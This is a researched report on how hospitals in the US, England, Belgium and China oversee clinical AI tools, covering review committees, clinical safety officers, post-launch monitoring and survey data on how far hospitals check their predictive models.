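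UW Health had no hospital-wide committee for its first tools, but a group tested them locally and kept monitoring them. This suggests a way to begin with fewer resources. A hospital can reasonably require local testing and monitoring for its first tool and set up a permanent committee once it has several. The risk is that each group develops its own habits in the meantime. UW Health had to bring older tools into the new system through a shortened review.

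### A nurse's proposal in the two systems

Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward wants a model that predicts which older patients will develop delirium, a sudden state of confusion, after an operation. He has noticed that staff often recognise it a day late. He has no budget and has never worked with a data scientist.

At Duke, a clinician who wanted a model to predict delirium after surgery would have to register it and find a team to develop or buy it. The team would test the model on old records and then run it silently, without showing its predictions to the staff treating patients. Suppose 400 older patients have surgery each month and 40 become delirious. If the model catches 28 of the 40, its measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. After three months, with 84 of 120 cases caught, the range narrows to about 61% to 77%. A small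 hospital with four cases a month would need two and a half years to collect 120.

Silent testing cannot show whether the warnings help patients, because nobody acts on them. To find that out, the nurses have to see the scores, and the team needs a plan for how they should respond to a high one. The proposal could stall at this stage even if the model is accurate. Preventing delirium takes staff time, for example to help patients walk or keep them awake during the day, and an AI committee cannot provide the nurses.

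At UW Health, the person making a request starts with an intake form and answers only the basic questions before the committee discusses the idea. If the committee likes it, it commissions a sub-committee with the expertise to complete the rest of the form. This helps a nurse, who can describe the problem on the ward but probably can't say how well calibrated a model is (whether, for instance, 20% of patients given a 20% risk of delirium become delirious).

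The sub-committee must test the model on UW Health's live data, and clinicians must check that it is predicting the right thing. The sub-committee must also consider how often the alarm goes off and how many patients staff must assess to find one real case. Any new clinical protocol needs approval from the hospital's usual bodies, and the managers concerned must agree to change their routines. UW Health treats introducing an AI tool as a clinical project, much like introducing a new treatment guideline, so a lack of nursing time should come up before launch.

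The nurse depends on other people's priorities in both systems. His proposal competes with those of professors who already have a model, a grant and a data analyst. Research faculty at UW Health have spoken well of the committee because it gives them a consistent route from a finished model to clinical use. Liao and colleagues had expected some resistance to central control but say most faculty supported it. They do not report what ward staff thought.

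### Stopping a tool already in use

Suppose both hospitals adopt the delirium model, and a year later the nurse sees that it has begun to flag nearly everyone who takes a certain new painkiller. At UW Health, he could take this to the sub-committee, which keeps meeting after launch at intervals that suit the tool. Its members know the model and have its performance figures. The larger committee oversees the process for re-evaluating and decommissioning models, and IT removes the software from the live system. Liao and colleagues do not name anyone who can suspend a tool between meetings.

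By the time Liao and colleagues published their 2022 paper, UW Health's committee had overseen ten successful deployments, two retirements and one tool that never went live, across nine applications. The paper uses "retirement" for a tool that worked properly but was no longer needed. One retired tool predicted very busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. The hospital stopped needing it after average patient numbers rose and regular staffing was increased to match.

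They treat these retirements, and the replacement of older models with better ones, as proof that monitoring works. The evidence is weaker than that because none of the listed cases involves a hospital withdrawing a tool that was failing in use, which is the kind of case the nurse would bring. A hospital may replace a model because a researcher has built a better one, without having noticed anything wrong with the first. The retired emergency model had lost its purpose because of a staffing change that managers would have known about without monitoring. The one rejected tool failed before it reached patients.

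At Duke, the nurse's complaint would presumably go first to the model's owner. The committee could also consider it at the tool's next review. *AEGIS*, a paper that compares Duke's design with an automated alternative, describes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review and says that Duke does not specify how it detects drift (dataset shift). The AEGIS system continuously compares new data with old data and raises an alarm when the difference passes a set limit. The paper favours its own system, but periodic review does have a real weakness, because a model that goes wrong in the week after a review can stay wrong until the next one unless somebody complains.

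Staff would still have to decide how to respond to an automated alarm. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers still need to establish which measurements should trigger action. In the nurse's case, a sudden rise in flagged patients might mean that the painkiller makes the model flag patients wrongly or that it causes delirium. Someone who knows the patients has to find out which. AEGIS is useful in such cases because it allows conditional approval and clinical review as well as full approval and rejection. A committee that can only approve or reject a tool may keep a doubtful one running because switching it off seems too drastic.

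Some AI tools can go unreviewed at both hospitals. UW Health's committee does not necessarily review AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is already well known. This exception covers some radiology AI, even though a hospital can still test and stop using a scan reader that it cannot modify. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI that a vendor includes in a larger product without marketing it as an algorithm. Duke's stricter rule has the same problem, because staff can register an algorithm only if they know they have one.

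### Doctors and nurses on the committees

An undated membership list in Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* has 14 names. Five are doctors and two are nurses, so clinicians hold at least half of the seats. The others include statisticians, a lawyer and specialists in regulation. Posts have changed since. Pencina is listed as vice dean for data science, but by 2026 Duke Health was giving that title to Chris Lindsell.

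The list identifies none of the seven as a front-line clinician. One of the nurses is Duke's chief nursing information officer, and the other holds a named chair in nursing. Four of the doctors have informatics or data science posts, and the fifth is a vice chair for clinical operations in surgery. Some also treat patients, but they sit on the committee because of their leadership or academic work. This arrangement fits Mintzberg's prediction that control would move to specialists and committees.

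A chief nursing information officer has some advantages over a ward nurse as a committee member. A ward nurse can speak for one ward, while Duke's committee reviews tools for many hospitals and clinics. The officer can also have an analyst look into a complaint, and can attend meetings without finding someone to cover a shift. But the people who run a hospital's information systems also have a stake in the tools working. At Duke, the same subcommittee handles implementation and monitoring, so some of the people who help launch a tool also judge whether it is working well.

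Seven of the 14 members co-chair a subcommittee. This gives them more influence over the evidence than the other members, because they are well placed to decide what questions a team must answer. Three of the seven are doctors and none is a nurse. The committee's two nurses can speak and presumably vote when a model reaches the full committee, but by then the subcommittees have done much of the detailed work.

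Both nurses, Michael Cary and Kay Lytle, and the programme's director, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, helped to write the 2026 commentary on nurses in AI governance. Cary and colleagues argue that nurses are under-represented in AI governance across American health care. They ask hospitals to give nurse leaders protected time for committee work, training in AI and access to data so that these leaders can review a model's inputs and outputs. They also want each committee to define what its members have the right to decide.

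A nurse's influence may depend most on access to data. A member who sees only the owner's slides can ask why false alarms are rising but can't check the answer. Cary and colleagues cite Duke's framework as a practical model, so their criticism is not aimed specifically at their own committee. They concede that few studies have measured how much tools improve when nurses help to design them. The argument for including nurses therefore rests mainly on nurses' knowledge of the work and on cases like the sepsis alerts.

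UW Health's committee includes a law professor and staff from the diversity office, and it keeps in touch with the hospital's medical ethicists. Front-line clinicians are more likely to have a say in its sub-committees, which need people who know the particular tool and the work around it. For example, an emergency department nurse can contribute a great deal to a group looking at falls there. But sub-committees work within principles set by the main committee, so they can recommend a higher threshold for one alert but can't decide that the hospital has too many alerts.

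### What clinicians do after launch

Such committees put most of their visible effort into approval, and some evidence suggests that clinicians become less involved afterwards. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. According to Yesil, the reviewers have published a six-point checklist to address this.

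Yesil's short commentary does not name the review or its authors, so readers can't check how they chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal. Its title also overstates the finding. Deployment studies often end soon after launch, and may omit a committee that meets quarterly because it isn't part of the research. UW Health's sub-committees would count as a formal mechanism on most definitions. The finding is still plausible, given that participants told Ganesh and colleagues that monitoring was an afterthought.

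A larger review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (July 2026), is easier to assess. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues searched four databases for evidence on what happens to clinical AI after development. They included 18 studies, only some of which followed tools in live use. Others tested models silently, developed monitoring methods or assessed hospitals' readiness. Direct evidence from live use was scarce, and it came mostly from rich countries and disproportionately from radiology.

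El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring led to action more readily when it was linked to a way of correcting the problem and to a body responsible for the tool. Useful signals included extra workload and user complaints as well as accuracy. This supports the basic idea behind Duke's and UW Health's committees, but the researchers warn against treating their conclusions as tested standards. They also left out most of what hospitals publish outside journals, so their review could have missed hospitals with good monitoring systems.

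The two reviews are compatible. Yesil looked at whether deployment studies describe a continuing role for clinicians, while El Arab and colleagues looked for any evidence on monitoring and upkeep. A hospital could have excellent automatic monitoring and still give ward staff no way to report that a tool is making their work harder.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a working system that combines live feedback from clinicians with controlled experiments, technical monitoring and cost tracking. According to the paper, no earlier publication had demonstrated all of these in a single continuous system. It also criticises research on AI note writers for measuring the wrong things. One trial with 20 clinicians and 8,527 patient encounters tracked documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.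 A committee that saw only those figures could conclude that the tool was working well even if it left allergies out of the notes.

Researchers at UW Health have measured what happened to patients after the hospital introduced a model that looks for signs of opioid misuse in inpatients' records. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* summarises the study, which included more than 51,000 adults. The model was about as good at prompting specialist consultations as staff working without it, and the odds of readmission within 30 days were 47% lower with it. However, readmission was a secondary outcome, and the study compared periods before and after the model's introduction, so other changes at the hospital may explain some or all of the difference. Even so, a committee can learn more from such a study than from another measure of a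 model's accuracy.

### Physician champions in Brussels

A hospital can also have clinicians who use a tool every day oversee it after launch. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 consensus of American specialists, recommends that a physician act as a tool's champion and keep reporting on how it affects decisions, teamwork and alert fatigue. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, already had a network of physician "EHR champions" when it built an AI assistant into its patient records. The assistant summarises records, finds information and drafts notes.

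The champions had no stated veto over the original launch, but they have more control over later versions. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* explains that the champions first try each new or changed model with real patients for a fixed period. The hospital then releases the model to everyone or rejects it based on their feedback. A doctor using the model on a ward round could notice within days that it confuses a patient's past blood clot with a current one, which a committee reviewing a report on the model might miss.

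The hospital can do this because it runs the model on its own server and decides when to update it. The server cost $400,000, but the hospital also uses it for research and other work, and a smaller model could run on equipment costing less than $50,000. A hospital that rents an assistant from a vendor may get the new version on the day the vendor releases it, even if the hospital's champions object.

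For everyday problems, the hospital relies on staff to rate the assistant's answers. The project team reviews the reports every month and investigates serious ones first. During a one-month pilot, 28 senior doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. One positive rating came with a comment explaining that the assistant had got the details of an eye operation wrong, so counting ratings alone would have missed the error.

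Some comments were useful. Two doctors pointed out that the assistant seemed unable to see pathology results or a patient's cancer history. But feedback became scarcer after the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. From May to October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it. The paper concludes that people report less once a tool becomes routine, and that hospitals need automatic monitoring as well as user feedback.

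This makes the champions more important, since they have an explicit task and a fixed period to do it in. But they are all physicians, while the assistant's users include nurses. A new version could work well for doctors preparing for a consultation but handle nursing notes badly, and the champions probably wouldn't notice. The hospital could correct this by adding nurses to the network and paying them for the time they spend testing. That would cost much less than a committee on Duke's scale, though the champions would still need somebody to set common standards for tools other than the assistant.

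### A hospital in Hebei that had to settle who was in charge

Duke, UW Health and Saint-Luc could each add AI oversight to a working organisation. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* that published governance standards usually assume such an organisation exists. They studied one large teaching hospital in Hebei Province, China, using 17 sets of internal documents and other materials from July 2024 to January 2026. The hospital introduced AI to question patients before consultations, support meetings about cancer treatment and monitor drug levels.

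In their view, AI projects often remain pilots because they depend on temporary money or individual enthusiasts, and nobody has a lasting mandate to run them. The Hebei hospital responded by issuing a formal administrative order that created a medical AI laboratory, with separate divisions for developing algorithms, clinical research and putting tools into practice. The consultation tool spread to five outpatient departments and had handled more than 24,000 patient interactions by the end of the study.

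These figures show that people used the tool, but not that it was safe or that clinicians controlled it. Most of the authors work at the hospital, and some helped to document the project as it happened. They present the work as a viewpoint based on one case, so it can't establish how common these problems are in Chinese hospitals. But their main conclusion agrees with UW Health's experience. They think a hospital can't put all of its capacity to govern AI in place beforehand, and develops much of it by dealing with conflicts and delays as they arise.

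In one of those conflicts, the hospital suspended one of the three AI services until it had clarified who had the authority to update it. Suspending the service was sensible, and it shows that somebody had the power to do so. It also shows that the hospital had begun using the service before settling who could change it. Duke's reviewers could have asked about this when the team first registered the tool.

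## The English NHS: clinical safety officers and chest-imaging AI

Duke Health and UW Health chose to set up their committees, and other American hospitals could choose not to. In England, national standards require every NHS hospital to have a trained clinician, called a clinical safety officer, assess new health software before staff use it on patients. In principle, every hospital therefore has an overseer, whereas many radiology departments had one only when somebody volunteered.

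### From hazard log to safety case

The DCB0129 standard is for companies that make health software, and DCB0160 is for organisations that deploy it. The current versions date from 2018, when the NHS extended them to medical devices, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). They apply to almost any product that provides electronic information for health or social care, so they cover scan readers, sepsis alerts and AI note writers.

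The maker assesses a product's general risks once and can give the same documents to every customer. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says hospitals can request these documents and should receive them. Each hospital must also make its own assessment, because a tool that is safe in one hospital can be dangerous in another with different staff and equipment. The hospital's assessment covers the tool's introduction, daily use, updates and removal.

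The hospital's clinical safety officer must be a clinician with training in digital safety. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, put the training at 9 to 12 hours, much of it self-led and online. They also think a good officer needs enough clinical experience to foresee how software will change the work around it, and enough confidence to challenge senior managers during a purchase.

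If a hospital buys a tool that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent ones to the top of the radiologists' queue, the clinical safety officer meets radiologists, radiographers and IT staff to list the ways it could contribute to harm. For example, the tool might mark an X-ray with a small tumour as routine, so that nobody reads it for a week. The officer enters this in the hazard log, with an estimate of how severe and how likely the harm is, and records what the hospital will do about it, such as limiting how long any X-ray can wait.

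The officer then uses the log to write a safety case, which argues, with evidence, that the tool is safe enough to use in that hospital. British nuclear regulation used safety cases long before hospitals did, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. The paper contrasts them with compliance-based approaches, which treat a product as safe if its maker has followed specified technical standards. A radiologist who knows the department has a two-week backlog can dispute a safety case that assumes images are read promptly, but would have little basis for disputing a certificate that the maker followed those standards.

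Whether the officer can stop a deployment is less clear. Under NHS guidance, hospitals should not adopt technology that does not meet the standards, and an officer who refuses to approve a safety case leaves the hospital without a document it is supposed to have. But the standards make "top management" accountable for what the hospital deploys, and no national body routinely checks that the documents exist. The officer's refusal therefore stops a tool only if executives, procurement or IT require approval before going ahead.

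### The standards' legal force in 2026

Both standards rest on section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and their current versions require hospitals to "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. In English public law, this generally means that a hospital has to take a standard seriously and needs a good reason to depart from it. Oskrochi and colleagues describe a stronger duty, calling the standards a legal requirement and writing that hospitals "must not" deploy software without the assessment.

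Parliament has since made a stricter duty possible. An amendment in force since July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another, in force since February 2026, allows the duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England says that the existing versions of both standards keep the weaker duty, but that future revisions will probably use the new powers. It consulted on revising the standards until 11 September 2026.

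The consultation included a question on whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all, according to HTN. Many AI tools that read scans are medical devices, so excluding them could take much of a hospital's AI out of the officer's remit. Device makers might welcome that, since they already have to satisfy the medical devices regulator. But DCB0160 requires the hospital to consider its own backlog, staffing and computers, which the regulator's assessment of the product doesn't cover.

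NHS England also held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in the first half of 2025. All 11 wanted to keep the standards mandatory, and all found important gaps in them, including in AI governance. Participants consistently thought the existing ways of ensuring compliance were too weak.

### A national count of missing safety cases

Oskrochi and colleagues made the first count of how many hospitals followed the standards by sending freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in February and March 2025. These were 197 trusts, including ambulance trusts, and 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services. Public bodies have a legal duty to answer such requests, and 204 (85%) did. Of these, 178 reported how many digital tools they were using, for a total of 14,747. A product used by ten trusts counts ten times, because each trust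 needs its own assessment.

Only 17.3% of the tools had both the maker's and the hospital's safety documents. Another 13.3% had one of the two, and 70.1% had neither. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions.) Five trusts and eight boards reported full compliance for all their tools. These trusts used up to 50 tools each, which suggests that a medium-sized trust could comply fully.

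The typical trust had both documents for about a quarter of its tools. Across all trusts' tools taken together, the figure was 16.7%, so trusts with a lot of software tended to do worse. Their officers may have had too much to assess. These trusts may also have kept fuller lists. Trusts disagreed widely about what to count, and a trust can improve its percentage by leaving tools off its list. One organisation counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient record software), while the longest list had 1,115 tools.

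The researchers did not count AI separately. AI tools may be more likely than average to have been assessed, because some organisations said they assessed only new or upgraded systems, and most hospital AI is recent. AI note writers are probably an exception, because a doctor can start using one on a laptop without a purchase or installation that would alert the safety officer. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that a letter from NHS England about these tools revealed how many clinicians did not know their legal obligations.

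A missing document does not prove that a tool is unsafe. The Digital Health Networks CSO Council, which represents clinical safety officers, has argued that systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for years. Their examples include QRISK2, a statistical calculator of the risk of heart attack and stroke. One company's software fed patients' records into it incorrectly, which affected at least 260,000 people. The error went unnoticed or uncorrected from 2009 to 2016, and reported incidents alone would not have given anyone reason to worry about it in 2015.

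Oskrochi sells clinical safety services to digital health companies, and a co-author, Keith Grimes, owns a consultancy that sells them to companies and NHS bodies. Both would gain if hospitals took the standards more seriously. But the figures come from the hospitals, which had an incentive to make them look better. Ben Jeeves, chair of the CSO Council, called the results "alarming" but was not surprised, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

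### Three days a year for each tool

In a follow-up analysis by the same researchers, published in August 2026, the trusts that answered had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent safety officers and integrated care boards had 0.4, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*.

The earlier study found an average of 107 tools per trust. The two averages do not come from exactly the same trusts, but together they suggest one full-time officer for about every 80 tools. Working about 220 days a year, an officer would have less than three days per tool to write the hazard log and safety case, review every update and look into anything that goes wrong. The real figure is probably lower, because organisations' comments indicated that officers usually do this work alongside another job. Twenty-two organisations could not say how much time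 they spent on the standards.

Eleven organisations had made the clinical safety officer role part of a senior leader's job, such as the chief nurse's or an associate medical director's. A chief nurse can tell other executives that a tool isn't ready and expect them to listen. But the researchers, quoted by BMJ Group, object that such leaders have "the least available time" for the work and get little chance to become good at it. A trust could have a full-time officer prepare the safety cases and a senior clinician close to the board defend them, though at 1.3 posts per trust, few can have much of a team.

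Safety officers themselves made similar complaints in a 2024 survey by the CSO Council. According to Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK* (2025), they reported too little capacity, a lack of support from senior leaders, and pressure to finish quickly, which can turn the process into a "tick-box" exercise. Lack of time also affects patient safety specialists, whom trusts appoint to work on safety in general. THIS Institute's *The patient safety specialist role* reports that 38% of survey respondents had no formally allocated time for the role.

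National figures on whom the officers report to are hard to find. The policy of one trust, RDaSH, links the review and upkeep of its clinical risk system to its Digital Transformation Group. This is practical because the group should know early which software is coming. But an officer who wants to delay a tool could have to make the case to the people responsible for introducing it. Oskrochi and colleagues want hospitals to give the role the same standing as the data protection officer, whom UK law protects from dismissal or penalty for doing the job.

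### Paying for chest-imaging AI

In 2023 the government created the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts for AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. The trusts received about £320,000 each on average and bought the tools through 12 imaging networks, regional groups set up to share and standardise imaging work. Because the programme had money and political support, it was a good test of what else hospitals need.

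Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, evaluated the programme between March and September 2024. The team, led from University College London, studied 10 of the 12 networks and looked closely at six trusts. They conducted 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. One of the two missing networks had no capacity to take part because it was having so much difficulty with the programme, so the study may understate the problems.

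NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and the first hospitals to start using the tools in December. The three networks the researchers followed most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, four, six and ten months late. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools with patients. The number had risen to 43 by June 2025, but about a third of the trusts were still without them a year and a half after the planned start.

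Some of the delay came from the suppliers. Sixteen companies bid to the networks in the study, and only two won contracts. Losing bidders asked for explanations, alleged bias and in some cases brought legal challenges. Contracting then took longer because the networks had no authority to sign for their member trusts.

The clinicians on the selection panels were in a weak position to judge the bids. Several said the suppliers had sent so much technical material that it did not help them decide, and some were not confident they could tell one AI product from another. Few bids dealt with the local computer systems, even though the networks had described these in their specifications. As in the radiology departments where procurement scored written evidence, panel members had to rely largely on documents. Some networks did ask suppliers for presentations, but a tool might not do in a local hospital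 what it did in a presentation.

IT staff then had to connect the chosen tool to each hospital's image archive and radiology records. Most networks had to repeat this work for each trust because the systems differed. One network had already given all its trusts the same systems, so it could do much of the work once. Another used the programme to standardise its systems, which delayed this tool but should help with the next one.

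Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* that doctors, radiographers and other staff did much of the preparation on top of their normal jobs. Trusts with a dedicated project manager found it much easier. Without one, clinicians had to arrange the meetings and chase the approvals themselves, learning how as they went. Although a project manager cannot decide whether a tool is safe, having one could relieve radiologists of administration and give them more time to assess safety.

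### Safety approval in the chest-imaging programme

Every trust in the programme ran its own approval process, with its own forms and meetings. Many were unwilling or unable to accept paperwork in another trust's format, so the networks could not prepare one set of documents for all of them. Some governance groups met so rarely that finished applications had to wait for the next meeting.

At one trust, the clinical safety officer got round this by joining an extended project meeting to go through the hazard documents with the team, and approval came faster. The officer could presumably also put questions directly to the people who knew the answers instead of exchanging written comments for weeks. However, an officer who works this closely with a project team when the deadline has already passed may find it harder to refuse approval.

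One hospital wanted only trained staff to see the AI's results, but a hazard assessment found that its imaging system did not control access for individual users. The team decided to keep a formal log of who had completed the training. They recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often. A supplier could not have found this hazard, because it arose from how the hospital had set up its log-ins.

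Other decisions in the programme deserved the same attention. The tools were supposed to support the person reading the scan, who had to form an independent opinion before looking at the AI's result. But eight of the ten networks also planned to have the AI sort scans by urgency, which affects patients before anyone has formed an opinion. Ramsay and colleagues add that hospitals would adjust the score at which the AI flags a scan as abnormal in the early months, to control demand for further imaging. A hospital short of CT appointments would have a reason to raise the score and accept that the AI will flag fewer early cancers. Raising it may be right, but that is a clinical decision, and an officer who assessed the tool at the old score should have to approve the new one.

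Before a network could receive its money, the programme required it to submit figures on how its service was performing, which were meant to show the AI's benefits. Seven networks struggled to produce them quickly. NHS England could set a similar condition for safety by releasing funds only when a trust's clinical safety officer has approved the safety case, which would give the officer a say that executives could not overlook.

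In June 2026 ministers promised £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every trust in England by 2029, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. Half of trusts already had it. The announcement credits the tools with an average of four days to analyse a scan, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". This comparison doesn't show that the AI saved time, because the average for all scans would be shorter than the time for the most complex ones even without it. Ramsay and colleagues also found that some networks were making other changes to their services, some of which seemed to be cutting backlogs before the AI was switched on. In the same announcement, the president of the Royal College of Radiologists called for "clinician-led implementation".

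### What the officer's signature is worth

Clinical safety officers have advantages that the volunteers in radiology lacked. They don't have to persuade the hospital that somebody should check its software, because a national standard already requires it. They can ask a supplier for its safety documents and expect to get them. A nurse who suspects that an alert is failing should be able to find out whom to tell, whereas not knowing this was the first obstacle for the junior doctor in the kidney-alert example.

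If the X-ray tool misses a tumour, the hazard log should show whether anyone foresaw this, what the hospital did about it and who approved the result. When an officer leaves, their successor can start from the log. Oskrochi and colleagues expect that patients harmed by software could use a missing safety case to argue that the hospital had been reckless. An officer can raise this risk with executives who care more about legal claims than hazard logs.

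But most of the software in the survey was in use without a documented safety case, so hospitals can evidently use software without the officer's approval. One organisation told the researchers that it did not request the supplier's safety documents during IT procurement. Michigan's committee had more practical power, even without a national standard to support it, because the IT department consulted it first.

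Some existing safety cases are probably poor. Oskrochi and colleagues mention officers who barely adapt a template, copy another hospital's case without tailoring it, or fail to update a case after the software changes. The standards include no audit of quality, so a trust with a complete set of bad documents still counts as fully compliant. Signing such documents is also risky for the officer. Senior management is formally accountable, but the officer's name is on the assessment. After an accident, an officer with three days a year for each tool could easily end up in what Ganesh and colleagues call a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

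The compliance study recommends that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, enforce the standards. Inspections would give hospital executives a reason to wait for the clinical safety officer's approval. But unless hospitals also employed more officers, inspections could lead to more copied templates.

The researchers also propose that a central body assess each product while hospitals manage the local risks. The chest-imaging programme is a good argument for this, since dozens of trusts had to assess products from the same two suppliers separately. A central team could study how often each product misses a tumour, using far more scans than any one trust has. The local officer could then spend the three days on matters that only someone in the hospital knows about, such as the shared log-ins.

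## Small and independent US hospitals: oversight with few staff

England's national standards call for a clinical safety officer in every hospital, but US hospitals largely decide for themselves who, if anyone, oversees their AI. Oversight is hardest for small hospitals and for independent ones, which have no multi-hospital health system behind them that could lend them an analyst.

### What hospitals report about their own checks

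The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital IT. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in the federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their EHR in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI here covers any statistical model that gives patients a risk score or sorts them into groups, such as a sepsis alert. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in health systems used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The figure was 50% among critical access hospitals, which the brief defines as having fewer than 25 beds and being at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

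In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% for bias (worse performance for some groups of patients). After launch, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored at least some models. These figures would include a hospital that had checked only one model out of twenty. The shares that had checked all or most of their models were lower, at 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% after launch. Independent hospitals did much worse on this stricter measure.

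| Checked all or most models, 2024 | In a health system | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 41% |
| Bias | 62% | 31% |
| Monitoring after launch | 62% | 38% |

Independents check predictive AI less, but fewer of them use it. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives similar results for both groups, with about 21% of all health-system hospitals and 22% of all independents using predictive AI without reporting accuracy checks on most of it. If independents catch up in using AI but not in checking it, their patients will be much more exposed to poorly checked AI.

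The survey does not show whether clinicians lead any of this work. When asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI models, 66% of hospitals named a committee or task force, 60% named department leaders, and 41%, the smallest share, named IT staff. Hospitals could tick several answers, and a quarter ticked four. A committee might consist of ward nurses or managers, and a department leader need not be a clinician. Another option groups the chief medical information officer, usually a doctor, with the director of technology.

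It is also a poor measure of how good the checks are. A hospital that tested a sepsis model on thirty old records could give the same answer as Michigan Medicine, which used more than 38,000 hospital stays. The question covers data from "your hospital or health system", so a 40-bed hospital can report an evaluation that its parent organisation carried out on patients in a distant city. The chief information officer typically fills in the form, and 15% of hospitals in 2024 answered that they did not know whether their models had been checked for accuracy. About half of the hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by hospital size, ownership and other characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for well-run hospitals being more eager to reply.

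The American Hospital Association (2026) has since added questions to its form about the share of tools for which the hospital has information on development and testing, and now asks separately about checks on generative AI. It still does not ask whether clinicians lead checks or what the checks involve.

### Why an earlier study found fewer checks

A study in Health Affairs used the 2023 survey, which 2,425 hospitals answered, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. MedTech Dive reported that, of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias. The 2024 figures were 82% and 74%, which suggests a large improvement in one year.

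Most of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. For 2023, Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals had checked at least some models for accuracy, but only 63% had checked all or most. For bias, the figures were 73% and 44%. The Health Affairs results are almost identical to the stricter figures, so that study very probably excluded hospitals that had checked only a few models. By the stricter count, the share of hospitals checking accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share checking for bias rose from 44% to 57%. That is real progress if the answers are reliable, but the share of independent hospitals checking accuracy fell from 44% to 41%.

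Money and skills probably explain much of the gap. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common in hospitals with higher profit margins and in those that built their own tools. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that hospitals tended to do all three kinds of check or none. In 2024, 47% of those with predictive models did all three on most or all of their models, and 33% did none on that scale. One likely reason is that the first check costs the most, since a hospital that has already found an analyst and extracted the data can add a test for bias fairly cheaply.

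*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), published in October, gives the newest results, which cover 2,203 hospitals in 2025. That year, 81% used some form of AI and 69% used predictive AI. The 69% is not a fall from 71%, because the new survey also asked about tools outside the EHR and the researchers counted "don't know" as not using AI.

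Generative AI had reached 77% of hospitals, most commonly for drafting notes from recorded consultations. Independent hospitals were still less likely to use it, but critical access hospitals were about as likely to use it as other hospitals with similar characteristics. Small hospitals are therefore acquiring tools that are harder to check than an alert. Staff can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but they can't find an omission in a note unless they know what the doctor and patient said. Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals checked these tools.

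### The hours in one quarterly check

Hospitals have little information to help them budget for oversight. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, reviewed 23 reports and other records, mostly about AI for paperwork, scheduling and similar tasks. They found that monitoring is recurring work that needs permanent staff, but none of their sources gave a cost estimate that another hospital could adopt.

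The most detailed count of hours comes from a Stanford study, *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022). It tested two models, one from Epic and one from Stanford, that predict a patient's risk of dying within about a year. Doctors use such predictions to decide which patients to ask about their wishes for end-of-life care. Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so the researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year, or two years in primary care, and compared the answers with the models' predictions.

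The audit was worth doing because it found a problem that a hospital looking only at overall accuracy would not have seen. On the cancer wards, Epic's model missed all 13 cases in which doctors would not have been surprised if a Hispanic man whose race was recorded as "other" died. The number is small, and the doctors could have been wrong about some of these patients.

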